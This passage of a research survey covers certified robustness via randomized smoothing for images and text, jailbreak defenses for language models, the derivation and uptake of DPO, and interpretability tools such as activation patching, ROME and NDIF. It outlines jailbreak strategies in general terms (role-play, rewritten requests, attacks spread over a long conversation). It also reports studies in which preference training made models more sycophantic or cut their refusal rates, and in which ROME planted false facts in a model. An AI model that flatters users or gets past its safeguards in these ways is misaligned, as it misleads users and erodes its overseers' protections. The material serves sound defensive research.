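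Park and colleagues, also at Carnegie Mellon, trained a second network to predict the result of the vote from the original image. It replaces up to 10,000 runs with one, and its certified accuracy is within 0.84 percentage points of the standard method's. After about 100,000 images, it has saved as much computation as its training used. But the guarantee is weaker, because it assumes that new images come from the same source as the ones used to calibrate the system. An attacker's images don't come from that source, so the fast network could be wrong about them.

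### Borrowing someone else's model

Training on noisy images makes a classifier less accurate and rules out using one that someone else has already trained. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoided this by putting a denoiser, a model that removes noise, in front of an ordinary pretrained classifier. The denoiser still needed special training, and when the team couldn't see inside the classifier, the results were worse than those of Cohen and colleagues.

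Meanwhile, companies were developing very good denoisers to generate images. These diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), from Google and Carnegie Mellon, combined a public diffusion model of 552 million parameters with a public classifier of 305 million. They trained neither model, and the method took fewer than 15 lines of code.

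The table compares the two sets of ImageNet results. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the system labels correctly and certifies to at least the given radius. Ordinary accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly.

| Radius | Certified accuracy, Cohen and colleagues | Ordinary accuracy, Cohen and colleagues | Certified accuracy, Carlini and colleagues | Ordinary accuracy, Carlini and colleagues |
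|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 71.1% | 82.8% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 54.3% | 77.1% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 44% | 29.5% | 60.0% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 13.1% | 60.0% |

An undefended classifier's accuracy often falls to near zero under attack at a radius of 0.5, so even 49% was a large improvement. Ordinary accuracy is lower in the bottom rows because larger radii require more noise.

The borrowed models beat the best earlier result by 14 percentage points at a radius of 0.5, but at a radius of 3.0 they did worse than a method with a specially trained classifier, which reached 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues suspect that when an image is very noisy, the diffusion model adds details that belong to a different object.

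Some of the improvement came from the large datasets used to train the borrowed classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 fell from 63% to 55.7% when the team used a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10. Most university groups would have struggled to train the larger models, but any of them could download the weights.

They would still need compute for certification. At the speed Carlini and colleagues report, certifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at one noise level takes about 340 hours on one A100, or three and a half days on four.

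### What the certificate leaves out

A certificate guarantees that the answer won't change, not that it is right. In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out that a classifier that gives the same answer to every image would always be certified. Researchers avoid this problem by measuring certified accuracy, which requires the correct labels, but those labels aren't available in deployment. If an attacker has already altered an image, the system may certify the wrong answer.

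Cullen and colleagues, mostly at the University of Melbourne, worry that the word "guarantee" will lead people to neglect other security measures. They add that attackers who can see the certificates learn where to look for adversarial examples, so only trusted users should have access to the certificates. The guarantee usually doesn't cover rotating or shifting an image, because this changes many pixels by large amounts even though the picture looks much the same.

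The certified radii are also small. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes them as typically smaller than changes people can't see, which fits the example of three-quarters of a brightness level. Adversarial examples remain relevant to current AI because many language models now accept images, and no defense yet scales to these models, comes with a proof and also protects them in practice.

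### From pixels to words

Attacks on language models usually change words and meaning. Many are jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Gaussian noise doesn't help here because it is numerical and can't be added to words. Researchers instead delete, hide or replace words at random, take a vote over the model's outputs on the altered copies, and measure an attack's size by the number of words it changes.

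Suppose a classifier votes on many copies of a 20-word text, each showing only four words chosen at random. Changing one word affects 20% of the copies, changing two affects 37%, and changing three affects 51%. Suppose also that the correct answer originally had 90% of the vote and the only alternative had 10%. Each vote that switches reduces the lead by two votes, so two changed words can reduce the 80-point lead by at most 74 points, while three could overturn it. The certified radius is therefore two words, which requires the classifier to be right 90% of the time while seeing a fifth of the text.

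Recent results are in the same range. *CluCERT*, by Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) at the University of Exeter, makes copies of each text with some words replaced by synonyms, then discards copies whose meaning has changed. The average certified radius was 1.58 words for judging whether movie reviews were positive, 3.51 for sorting news stories by topic and 1.16 for school mathematics problems. The team tested GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, through an API. With 1,000 copies of each of 2,000 examples, one dataset takes about two million model runs. A Royal Society grant, Nvidia's academic program and the university's cluster supported the work.

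Even these small radii depend on assumptions. The formula includes a factor for how reliably the synonyms preserve the meaning, and if that factor is set too low, the radius is too large. The system also reduces each text to its most important words before certifying it, so the radius doesn't directly limit what an attacker can do to the original. When Wang and colleagues ran two standard attacks on another model with their defense in place, the attacks succeeded between 27% and 41% of the time.

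Another approach deletes words at random and covers insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), also at Melbourne, delete a larger share of longer texts, which can lose more words and still be understandable. They report that the median number of altered texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a 200-token text with a vocabulary of 50,000, that corresponds to only roughly five more changed tokens, because there are ten million possible single substitutions and each further substitution multiplies the number by millions.

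These methods certify classifiers, which choose from a short list of answers. They could suit a filter that labels prompts as safe or harmful, but a chatbot writes free text, and many replies can be acceptable. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which deals with tampered training data, explains that requiring every token to stay the same is too strict. A reply that begins with a different word can still be a refusal. The paper therefore also provides certificates that an attacker can't make the model produce a particular harmful output.

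SmoothLLM, described in the thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), applies smoothing to jailbreaks. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and combines the model's replies. This tends to stop jailbreaks that depend on an exact string of characters. But the original guarantee assumed that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that success rates decline gradually instead, and replaced the assumption with a probability estimated from two known kinds of attack. This is more realistic, but the guarantee may not hold for new attacks, and protection against those was the original reason for wanting proofs.

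*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) removes parts of the prompt at random, and *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of smoothing defenses in general. The second paper's method also works on closed models, so a university group could study it with only API access.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic and ETH Zurich, doubt that this line of work can succeed. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, they argue that limiting the size of a change made sense for images because a large change, such as replacing a cat with a dog, should change the answer. A language model should never produce harmful output, whatever the prompt, so an attacker has no reason to stay close to any particular text. The attacker can rewrite the whole request, invent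 a role for the model to play or spread the attack over a long conversation. A certificate for two changed words doesn't cover any of these attacks. Two of the paper's four authors, Carlini and Tramèr, are familiar with certification, having also led the work on diffusion models.

One way around the objection is to put the limit on the output. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), mostly at the University of Oxford, consider models with a narrow job, such as customer support. Their method gives an upper bound on the probability that the model will produce text outside its subject, even under attack. This seems more promising for language models than counting changed words, but someone has to define the permitted subject, which is hard for a general-purpose assistant.

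Without a usable proof, researchers have to rely on experiments again, and these are expensive to run on language models. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that outsiders broke more than 50 published defenses in the earlier research. It predicts that this is unlikely to happen again with language models, because attacks are inefficient, the models cost a lot to run and many researchers can't afford to check other people's defenses.

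## Theory: direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), an alignment training method that a Stanford University team derived in 2023, has changed how companies train language models. It replaces reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a much more complicated procedure, with an ordinary fine-tuning run and a few lines of code.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

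Pre-training teaches a model to continue text, including text that is wrong or harmful. Developers want good answers instead, but nobody can write a formula for a good answer. People can fairly easily say which of two answers is better, and RLHF uses those choices for training. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern in March 2022. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a 2026 podcast with written notes, describes its three steps:

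1. Developers fine-tune the pre-trained model on examples of good answers.
2. People compare answers that the model has written to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give each answer a score, called its reward.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The usual algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO).

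Step 2 needs a rule that connects rewards with choices, usually the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is logistic(r(A) − r(B)), where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 for A gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

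The reward model is reliable only for text similar to what people compared, and a language model trained against it can end up with wrong or needlessly complicated answers that still score well. Step 3 therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a single prompt, the goal is to maximize the average, over the answers y that the model writes, of

r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))

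Here π(y) is the probability that the model being trained (the "policy," in reinforcement learning) assigns to answer y, and π₀(y) is the starting model's probability for the same answer. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two models differ and is zero only if they are identical. A larger β increases the penalty.

RLHF takes a lot of compute because the model has to generate answers throughout training. PPO also normally keeps four models in memory: the model being trained, a frozen copy of the starting model, the reward model, and a value model that is also being trained, to predict rewards. If each has seven billion parameters, and the two being trained take 16 bytes per parameter while the others take two, they need about 252 gigabytes in total. Training is also often unstable, so a group may need several attempts.

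### The derivation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. They started from the same objective. Dividing it by −β turns the problem into minimizing the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − r(y)/β, and the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

log( π(y) / (π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)) )

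The denominator is the starting model's probability for the answer, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. These products don't add up to 1 over all possible answers, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each by their sum, Z, fixes this. The quantity to minimize is then the KL divergence between the model and the new probabilities, minus log Z. Training can't change Z, and the divergence is lowest, at zero, when the two match. The best possible model is therefore

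π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Suppose β is 0.1 and two answers start out equally likely, but one has a reward 0.1 higher. The best model gives that answer about 2.7 times the probability of the other.

Earlier papers had reached the same solution, but it was hard to use because Z is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation around to write the reward in terms of the model:

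r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

Comparing any model with its starting point therefore gives an implied reward for every answer, which is why the paper is subtitled *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

Z is still in this equation, but the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so β log Z is the same for both and cancels. If A is the answer that the person preferred and B is the rejected one, the loss for that pair is

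−log logistic( β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B)) )

Training minimizes the average of this loss over all pairs. It needs a fixed set of comparisons and only two models, the one being trained and the frozen copy. In the seven-billion-parameter example, that takes 126 gigabytes of memory, half as much as PPO.

Rafailov and colleagues also proved that the change of variables loses no generality, provided the starting model gives every answer some probability. For any reward function, there is a model whose implied reward predicts the same preferences and leads to the same best model. This equivalence applies to the ideal solution and assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes people's choices correctly. With a limited set of comparisons, DPO and PPO can produce quite different models.

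### A worked comparison

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has changed the log-ratio, log(π(y)/π₀(y)), to +2 for the preferred answer and −1 for the rejected one. The preferred answer is now about 7.4 times as likely as before training, and the rejected answer about 0.37 times as likely. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. The implied probability that a person prefers the first answer is logistic(0.3), or about 0.57, and the loss is −log(0.57), or about 0.55. Before training, both log-ratios were 0, the probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69.

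The next adjustment raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Its size is proportional to one minus the preference probability, here 0.43, so pairs that the model ranks wrongly have more influence. The Stanford team found that a simpler loss without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

A preference probability of 95% would require the log-ratios to differ by about 29. With β at 0.5, a difference of about 6 would be enough, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. The loss depends only on the difference, so log-ratios of −1 and −4 would also give a margin of 0.3 and a loss of 0.55, even though the preferred answer had become less likely.

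### The original experiments

Rafailov derived the loss and Eric Mitchell wrote the first implementation. They shared first authorship with Archit Sharma, and three professors supervised. A Stanford research center supplied part of the compute. The funding included a Stanford seed grant and a grant from the US Office of Naval Research. The largest model had six billion parameters.

In the first task, GPT-2 Large continued movie reviews in a positive tone. An existing classifier of positive and negative text supplied the true reward, so the team could measure how much reward each method earned at a given KL divergence. Over 22 training runs, DPO had the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence. It beat PPO even when PPO could use the true reward.

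The second task was summarizing Reddit posts with the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. People comparing the two methods directly chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. Fine-tuning on the preferred summaries alone hardly helped. On news articles, which neither model was trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with human-written summaries and PPO won 26%.

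For the third task, dialogue, the team trained Pythia-2.8B on comparisons from a set of 170,000 conversations published by Anthropic. DPO did about as well as generating 128 answers to each prompt and returning the one with the highest reward, a method too slow for normal use. The team used this method as a stand-in for PPO because they tested a publicly available PPO model and could not get it to beat the base Pythia model.

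### Uptake

DPO arrived when many groups outside the big companies were failing to reproduce RLHF. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that most open "aligned" models of the time had only been fine-tuned on good answers, and that finding the right data and settings for DPO took until the fall of 2023. Zephyr-Beta, from the company Hugging Face, and Tülu 2, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), then showed that the method worked, and research outside companies on alignment training grew quickly.

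Meta used DPO for Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters, almost 70 times as many as the largest model in the Stanford experiments. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), DPO needed less compute than PPO for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. Meta set β to 0.1, as the Stanford team had for most of its experiments. It repeated the process for six rounds, using mostly new comparisons of answers from its latest models. It still used a reward model to select good answers for fine-tuning.

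*Jais 2* (2026) describes an Arabic-centered model trained with DPO on more than 200,000 preference pairs. It lists Alibaba's Qwen 3, Meta's Llama 4 and Microsoft's Phi-4 among other models trained with DPO.

The leading training recipes have since changed. Interconnects dates the change to DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, which made large-scale reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers the main stage of training. Finbarr Timbers, who worked on Ai2's Olmo models, says on the podcast that almost all leading developers then dropped DPO and made preferences part of the reward in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek went further with V4, from April 2026, by training more than ten specialist models and then training one general model to imitate them.

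DPO remains common elsewhere. *WildTrace* (2026) still describes fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical combination. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) puts DPO between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, while the French company Mistral put it last in *Ministral 3* (2026). Mistral used online DPO, in which the model writes new answers during training and a reward model chooses between them, two steps that the original method removed.

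*Apertus 1.5* (2026), from a Swiss project, also used online DPO, with another language model as judge. The run for its eight-billion-parameter model took less than 12 hours on 24 machines with four GPUs each. That is at most 1,152 GPU-hours, or 12 days on four of the same GPUs, which is within reach of a well-equipped university group. The 70-billion-parameter model needed up to six times as much compute, plus an earlier round of ordinary DPO.

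### Does reinforcement learning work better?

ChatGPT and Claude were trained with PPO, while DPO did best on academic benchmarks. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), based mainly at Tsinghua University, suspected the reason was that academics had not tuned PPO well. They also identified a weakness in DPO's theory.

A starting model might give two possible answers a probability of 50% each and a third answer 0%. If the only comparison in the data ranks the first answer above the second, DPO's loss reaches its minimum once the second answer has no probability, however the other two share the rest. A model that gives the third answer 90% and the first 10% therefore minimizes the loss, though nobody judged the third answer. PPO's penalty rules this out. The Stanford proof excludes starting probabilities of exactly zero, but the same problem would arise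 with a tiny positive probability, because DPO's loss would still not depend on the third answer. In a small simulation, Xu and colleagues saw DPO raise the probability of one such unjudged answer from 0.11 to 0.23.

They then trained Llama 2 7B on comparisons that favored safe answers over helpful ones. The table shows how much DPO's results depended on the data. The helpfulness score is relative to another model's, and higher is better.

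| Training method | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on general instructions only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO after that | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further fine-tuning on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, using only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Four rounds of DPO on newly written answers | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |

Repeated DPO was as safe as PPO but much less helpful. The gap was larger on difficult programming problems, where a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% after fine-tuning, 22.4% after PPO, none after DPO, and 3.2% after repeated DPO.

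Yet the same experiments show why groups wanted an alternative to PPO. On the easiest problems in another programming test, a standard PPO setup cut the model's success rate from 38.6% to 18%. Raising it to 44.4% required rescaling the learning signal, processing far more examples at a time and gradually updating the reference model. A group with little experience or spare compute could easily have stopped at 18%.

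*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found a smaller difference when both methods used the same data. PPO scored 1.3 points higher in reasoning, 2.9 in coding and 2.3 in safety, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness on average. Meta may have found the opposite partly because it collected new comparisons in every round, which keeps the data close to what the model currently writes.

The Apertus results also suggest that new answers matter more than the choice of algorithm. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the smaller model scored 80.2% after fine-tuning. Ordinary DPO left the score at 80%, while online DPO raised it to 86.1% and reinforcement learning raised it to 85.8%. Reinforcement learning followed by online DPO raised it to 89.6%.

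### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

In practice, DPO often lowers the probability of both answers but lowers the rejected answer's faster, which widens the margin between them. The lost probability goes to other answers, and Razin, Malladi and colleagues at Princeton showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) that these can mean the opposite of the preferred answer. They trained small models on single prompts with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never," the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and much of the difference went to "Yes."

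The team attributes this to the model representing similar answers by similar lists of numbers. Making "Never" less likely therefore also affects "No," and the difference between their lists may point toward an unrelated or opposite answer. The effect can also undo safety training. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse dangerous requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

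*DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same loss of probability on test data, so the problem isn't limited to the training pairs. One remedy, which Meta used for Llama 3, adds a term to the loss that rewards the model for keeping the preferred answer likely. Razin and colleagues got better results by removing the pairs whose two answers had the most similar representations in the model. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proposes changing the penalty.

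Preference data can cause other unwanted behavior even when DPO works as intended. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 went along with the user's opinion (sycophantic agreement) more than twice as often after the DPO stage, and that the rate stayed high after reinforcement learning. Much of the data simply treated a large model's answers as better than a small model's. Training only on pairs judged by a GPT model led to less sycophancy.

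### Is it safety research?

DPO's loss has no term for safety. If the data favor refusals of dangerous requests, the model should learn to refuse, and the same code trains it to comply if someone swaps the labels. Rafailov and colleagues described control over a model's behavior as crucial for safe and capable systems, but they didn't measure safety. In the dialogue task, they asked GPT-4 only which answer was more helpful.

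The Apertus project measured many effects of preference training at once. The table shows the change in each score, in percentage points.

| Area | 8-billion-parameter model | 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | +3.9 | +5.4 |
| Following the project's charter of values | +22.5 | +21.3 |
| Knowledge | +13.0 | +2.3 |
| Mathematics | +4.1 | +4.8 |
| Reasoning | +2.6 | +2.7 |
| Tool use | +13.1 | +12.5 |
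| Chat | +8.7 | +25.9 |

Some training prompts were about safety, but the judge in the online stage scored answers only for helpfulness. The smaller model's safety score still rose, even though it had no other preference training. The team had found that a judge's ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following were highly correlated, so it saw little reason to collect all four.

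The Apertus figures don't clearly show safety improving more than capability alone would predict, which is Ren and colleagues' standard for avoiding safetywashing. Tool use scores improved far more than safety scores, although points on different tests aren't directly comparable. But alignment training is supposed to make a model do what people intend, and the large gains on the charter suggest that it did.

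DPO is best described as a general training method that also made one kind of safety research affordable. Because the Princeton team could train models with one to eight billion parameters itself, it was able to discover that training a model to refuse may make it comply. That study is clearly safety research, but the original derivation of DPO is a borderline case, and any count of universities' safety work depends partly on whether it includes such cases.

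## Interpretability: the National Deep Inference Fabric

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to explain what it does. The Princeton team that saw DPO make preferred answers less likely used interpretability to trace the problem to the model's internal representations of its answers, which are lists of numbers. Researchers doing this work need access to a model's internals, which an ordinary API doesn't provide, and for large models they also need more GPU memory than most university groups have. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), at Northeastern University in Boston, addresses the memory problem by letting many researchers experiment on one shared copy of a large model.

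Two models can give the same answer for different reasons. One may refuse a dangerous request because it has learned to avoid harm, and another because it has recognized a safety test. Their answers look identical through an API. A researcher with access to a model's internals can read its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input, and change some of them to see how the answer changes.

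### Activation patching

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer updates the hidden state, a list of numbers the model keeps for every token. Activation patching tests what a hidden state contributes by copying it from one run of the model into another.

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, give an example that uses Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 32 layers:

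1. Run the model on "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and save the hidden state of the last token in "Colosseum" after the sixth layer.
2. Run the model on "The Louvre is located in the city of," which it would normally complete with "Paris."
3. After the sixth layer of this second run, replace the hidden state of the last token in "Louvre" with the saved one.
4. Let the other 26 layers run as usual and read the answer.

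The answer changes to "Rome." The second prompt still contains the word "Louvre," so the copied numbers carry enough information about the Colosseum to determine the city. A researcher can repeat the swap at every layer and token to map where in the model that information matters.

### Where a model keeps its facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a version of this method to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, stores facts. They ran the model three ways on each of 1,000 factual statements:

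1. In the clean run, the model completed a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle," and the team saved all the hidden states.
2. In the corrupted run, the team added random noise to the numbers representing "The Space Needle," which usually made the model answer wrongly.
3. In the restored run, the team kept the noise but put back one saved hidden state, then measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

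On average, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state, at layer 15 of 48 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, or nearly half.

Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. At the last token of the name, restoring the feed-forward output recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention output. Meng and colleagues proposed that the feed-forward parts of the middle layers look up facts about a subject once the model has processed its name.

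They tested this by trying to change individual facts. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats one of the weight matrices in a feed-forward part, W, as a lookup table. Multiplying W by a list of numbers k that represents a subject gives a list v that represents what the model knows about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME calculates the list k\* for the Space Needle, searches for a list v\* that makes the model answer "Paris," and replaces W with

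Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which equals v\*, so the table now returns the new fact. C describes how the lists k vary across Wikipedia text, and including it keeps changes to other facts as small as possible.

The table shows results for 7,500 false facts that the team inserted into GPT-2 XL one at a time. The first two columns show how often the model assigned a higher probability to the false answer than to the true one, for the original prompt and for reworded prompts. The last column shows how often it still assigned a higher probability to the true answer for similar subjects, which the edit should not have affected.

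| Method | Original prompt | Reworded prompts | Similar subjects unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning spread the false fact to subjects it didn't concern, and limited fine-tuning often failed when the wording changed. ROME largely avoided both problems. After an edit that made the physicist Pierre Curie a specialist in medicine, the model wrote about his work with "a fellow physician." It still mistakenly described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as an astronomer, as it had before the edit.

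ROME edits worked best at the middle layers and the last token of the subject's name, where the restored runs had also shown the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts. They presented ROME as a tool for studying models because it changes one fact at a time and only in one direction. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still name it as Seattle's most famous landmark.

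GPT-2 XL needs only three gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on a gaming graphics card. Open Philanthropy provided some of the funding through an AI alignment grant.

### Finding a fact doesn't show where to change it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) at Google and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill tested the connection between location and editing for individual facts. They took 652 facts that the six-billion-parameter GPT-J could reproduce, used ROME to edit each fact at nine layers, and compared each edit's success with the tracing result for the same fact and layer.

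Their tracing score was the share of the lost probability that restoring a state recovered. In one example, noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so a state that raised it to 0.462 would score 0.5. If a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it, edits should succeed more often where this score is high.

Higher tracing scores did not go with more successful edits. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing score and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing score raised this to 94.8%. For many facts, tracing pointed to layers well outside the range people normally edit, yet edits inside that range still worked.

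Edits scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other editing methods, models and measures of success. They also designed an editing task that resembled tracing as closely as possible. Tracing scores predicted success on that task, but always editing the same early or middle layer still worked better than choosing layers by their tracing scores.

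Both studies can be right. Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts, and both averages peak in the middle layers even though the results for individual facts don't match. Tracing shows where information affects an answer, while an edit may succeed by overriding that information somewhere else. The result matters for safety because many people hope to find and repair the part of a model responsible for a dangerous ability or a dishonest answer. Even after finding it, they would have to test separately where a repair works best.

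### Most studies use small models

Findings about GPT-2 XL may not hold for models hundreds of times larger. To see which models researchers study, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues started from the 411 works cited in a recent survey of interpretability. They kept the 184 papers that reported experiments on the internals of open-weight language models since 2019 and recorded the largest model in each.

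They compared these models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used no model that the team rated at 40% or higher. In 2019 and 2020, the median newly released open-weight model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the research papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

The sample comes from one survey's reference list, and for models without an MMLU score the team substituted the score of a model of similar size. A lack of hardware also can't explain the whole gap, because Mistral 7B, released in September 2023, scores about 60% on MMLU and fits on a gaming GPU. Some researchers probably prefer older, smaller models because experiments run faster and they can build on earlier findings. Hardware matters much more for the largest models.

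### Eleven GPUs to load one model

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 810 gigabytes. An A100 or H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a group needs at least 11 of them to load the model. Running it takes additional memory for the activations.

At the 2024 price of $19,000 each, 11 A100s cost $209,000. Because a server usually holds eight GPUs, the group also needs two servers that can work on one job together, which 41% of the academics in the Brown University survey didn't have. Storing each parameter in one byte would reduce the requirement to six GPUs, but this rounds the weights, which slightly changes the computations the researcher wants to study.

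The software also gets harder to write, because a researcher who wants to change one hidden state has to know how the model's layers and weights are divided among the GPUs and write the experiment to fit. David Bau, who helped lead the ROME study and now directs NDIF, puts the limit for most academics at about 100 billion parameters (*Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, 2024).

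### How NDIF runs an experiment

NDIF keeps large models in GPU memory and lets researchers send their experiments to them. Researchers write the experiments with NNsight, a free software library from the same team:

1. The researcher writes the experiment on an ordinary computer in PyTorch, the standard programming library for neural networks. NNsight downloads an outline of the model, with the size and arrangement of its parts but no weights.
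2. NNsight records the commands without running them and turns them into an intervention graph. The graph lists each operation, what it depends on, and the points where the experiment reads a value from the model or writes one back.
3. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, where it joins a queue for a model that is already in memory.
4. The server runs the model and carries out the researcher's operations at the chosen points. If the model occupies several GPUs, the server gathers the pieces of a hidden state before an operation uses it and divides them up again afterward.
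5. The server sends back only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

For the Louvre experiment, the graph reads the hidden state from the Colosseum prompt, writes it into the Louvre prompt and saves the model's output. The graph can't contain loops, so within one run a researcher can't use a value from a late layer to change an earlier one. The same code works on a small model on the researcher's own machine, and the researcher can send it to NDIF by changing one setting. Researchers can also train small additions to a model remotely, such as a probe, a simple program that learns to predict something from the activations.

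Returning only the saved values avoids very large downloads. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, with 16,384 numbers in each hidden state. At two bytes per number, the hidden states for a 1,000-token document take up about four gigabytes, while the probability of one word takes up a few bytes.

The intervention graph also makes sharing safer. Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, gives the company's researchers similar remote access but lets them run any code. One person's code could interfere with another's, so each user needs a separate copy of the model. NDIF applies each experiment's changes only during that experiment, so the next person in the queue gets the original model.

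### Fast to start, slower in a queue

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with running the same experiments on a GPU server reserved for one researcher. The table gives the time in seconds to prepare each model and then to run activation patching on 32 examples.

| Model | Where it ran | Preparation | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reserved server | 6.0 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | NDIF | 0.5 | 1.00 |
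| Llama 3.1 70B | Reserved server | 43.6 | 1.99 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | NDIF | 0.7 | 2.37 |

On the larger model, a first result takes about three seconds through NDIF and 46 seconds on the reserved server. Each batch then takes about 0.4 seconds longer through NDIF because of network communication, so the reserved server catches up after about 114 batches. For a researcher who already has enough GPUs, NDIF is convenient for short experiments but slower for long ones. Most academics don't have enough GPUs for the largest models, so this comparison doesn't apply to them.

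The team also tested Petals, which splits a model among volunteers' computers. The two systems were about equally fast at ordinary inference. NDIF was much faster at activation patching, because Petals has to send hidden states to the researcher's computer to be modified and then get them back.

NDIF slows down when many people use it. In a simulation with up to 100 simultaneous users of the 8B model, the typical waiting time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users and became less predictable. The server handled one request at a time, and the team planned to combine several users' requests in a single run. The simulated requests were very simple, with prompts of at most about 24 tokens. Long experiments on a 405-billion-parameter model would make other users wait much longer.

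### Funding and use

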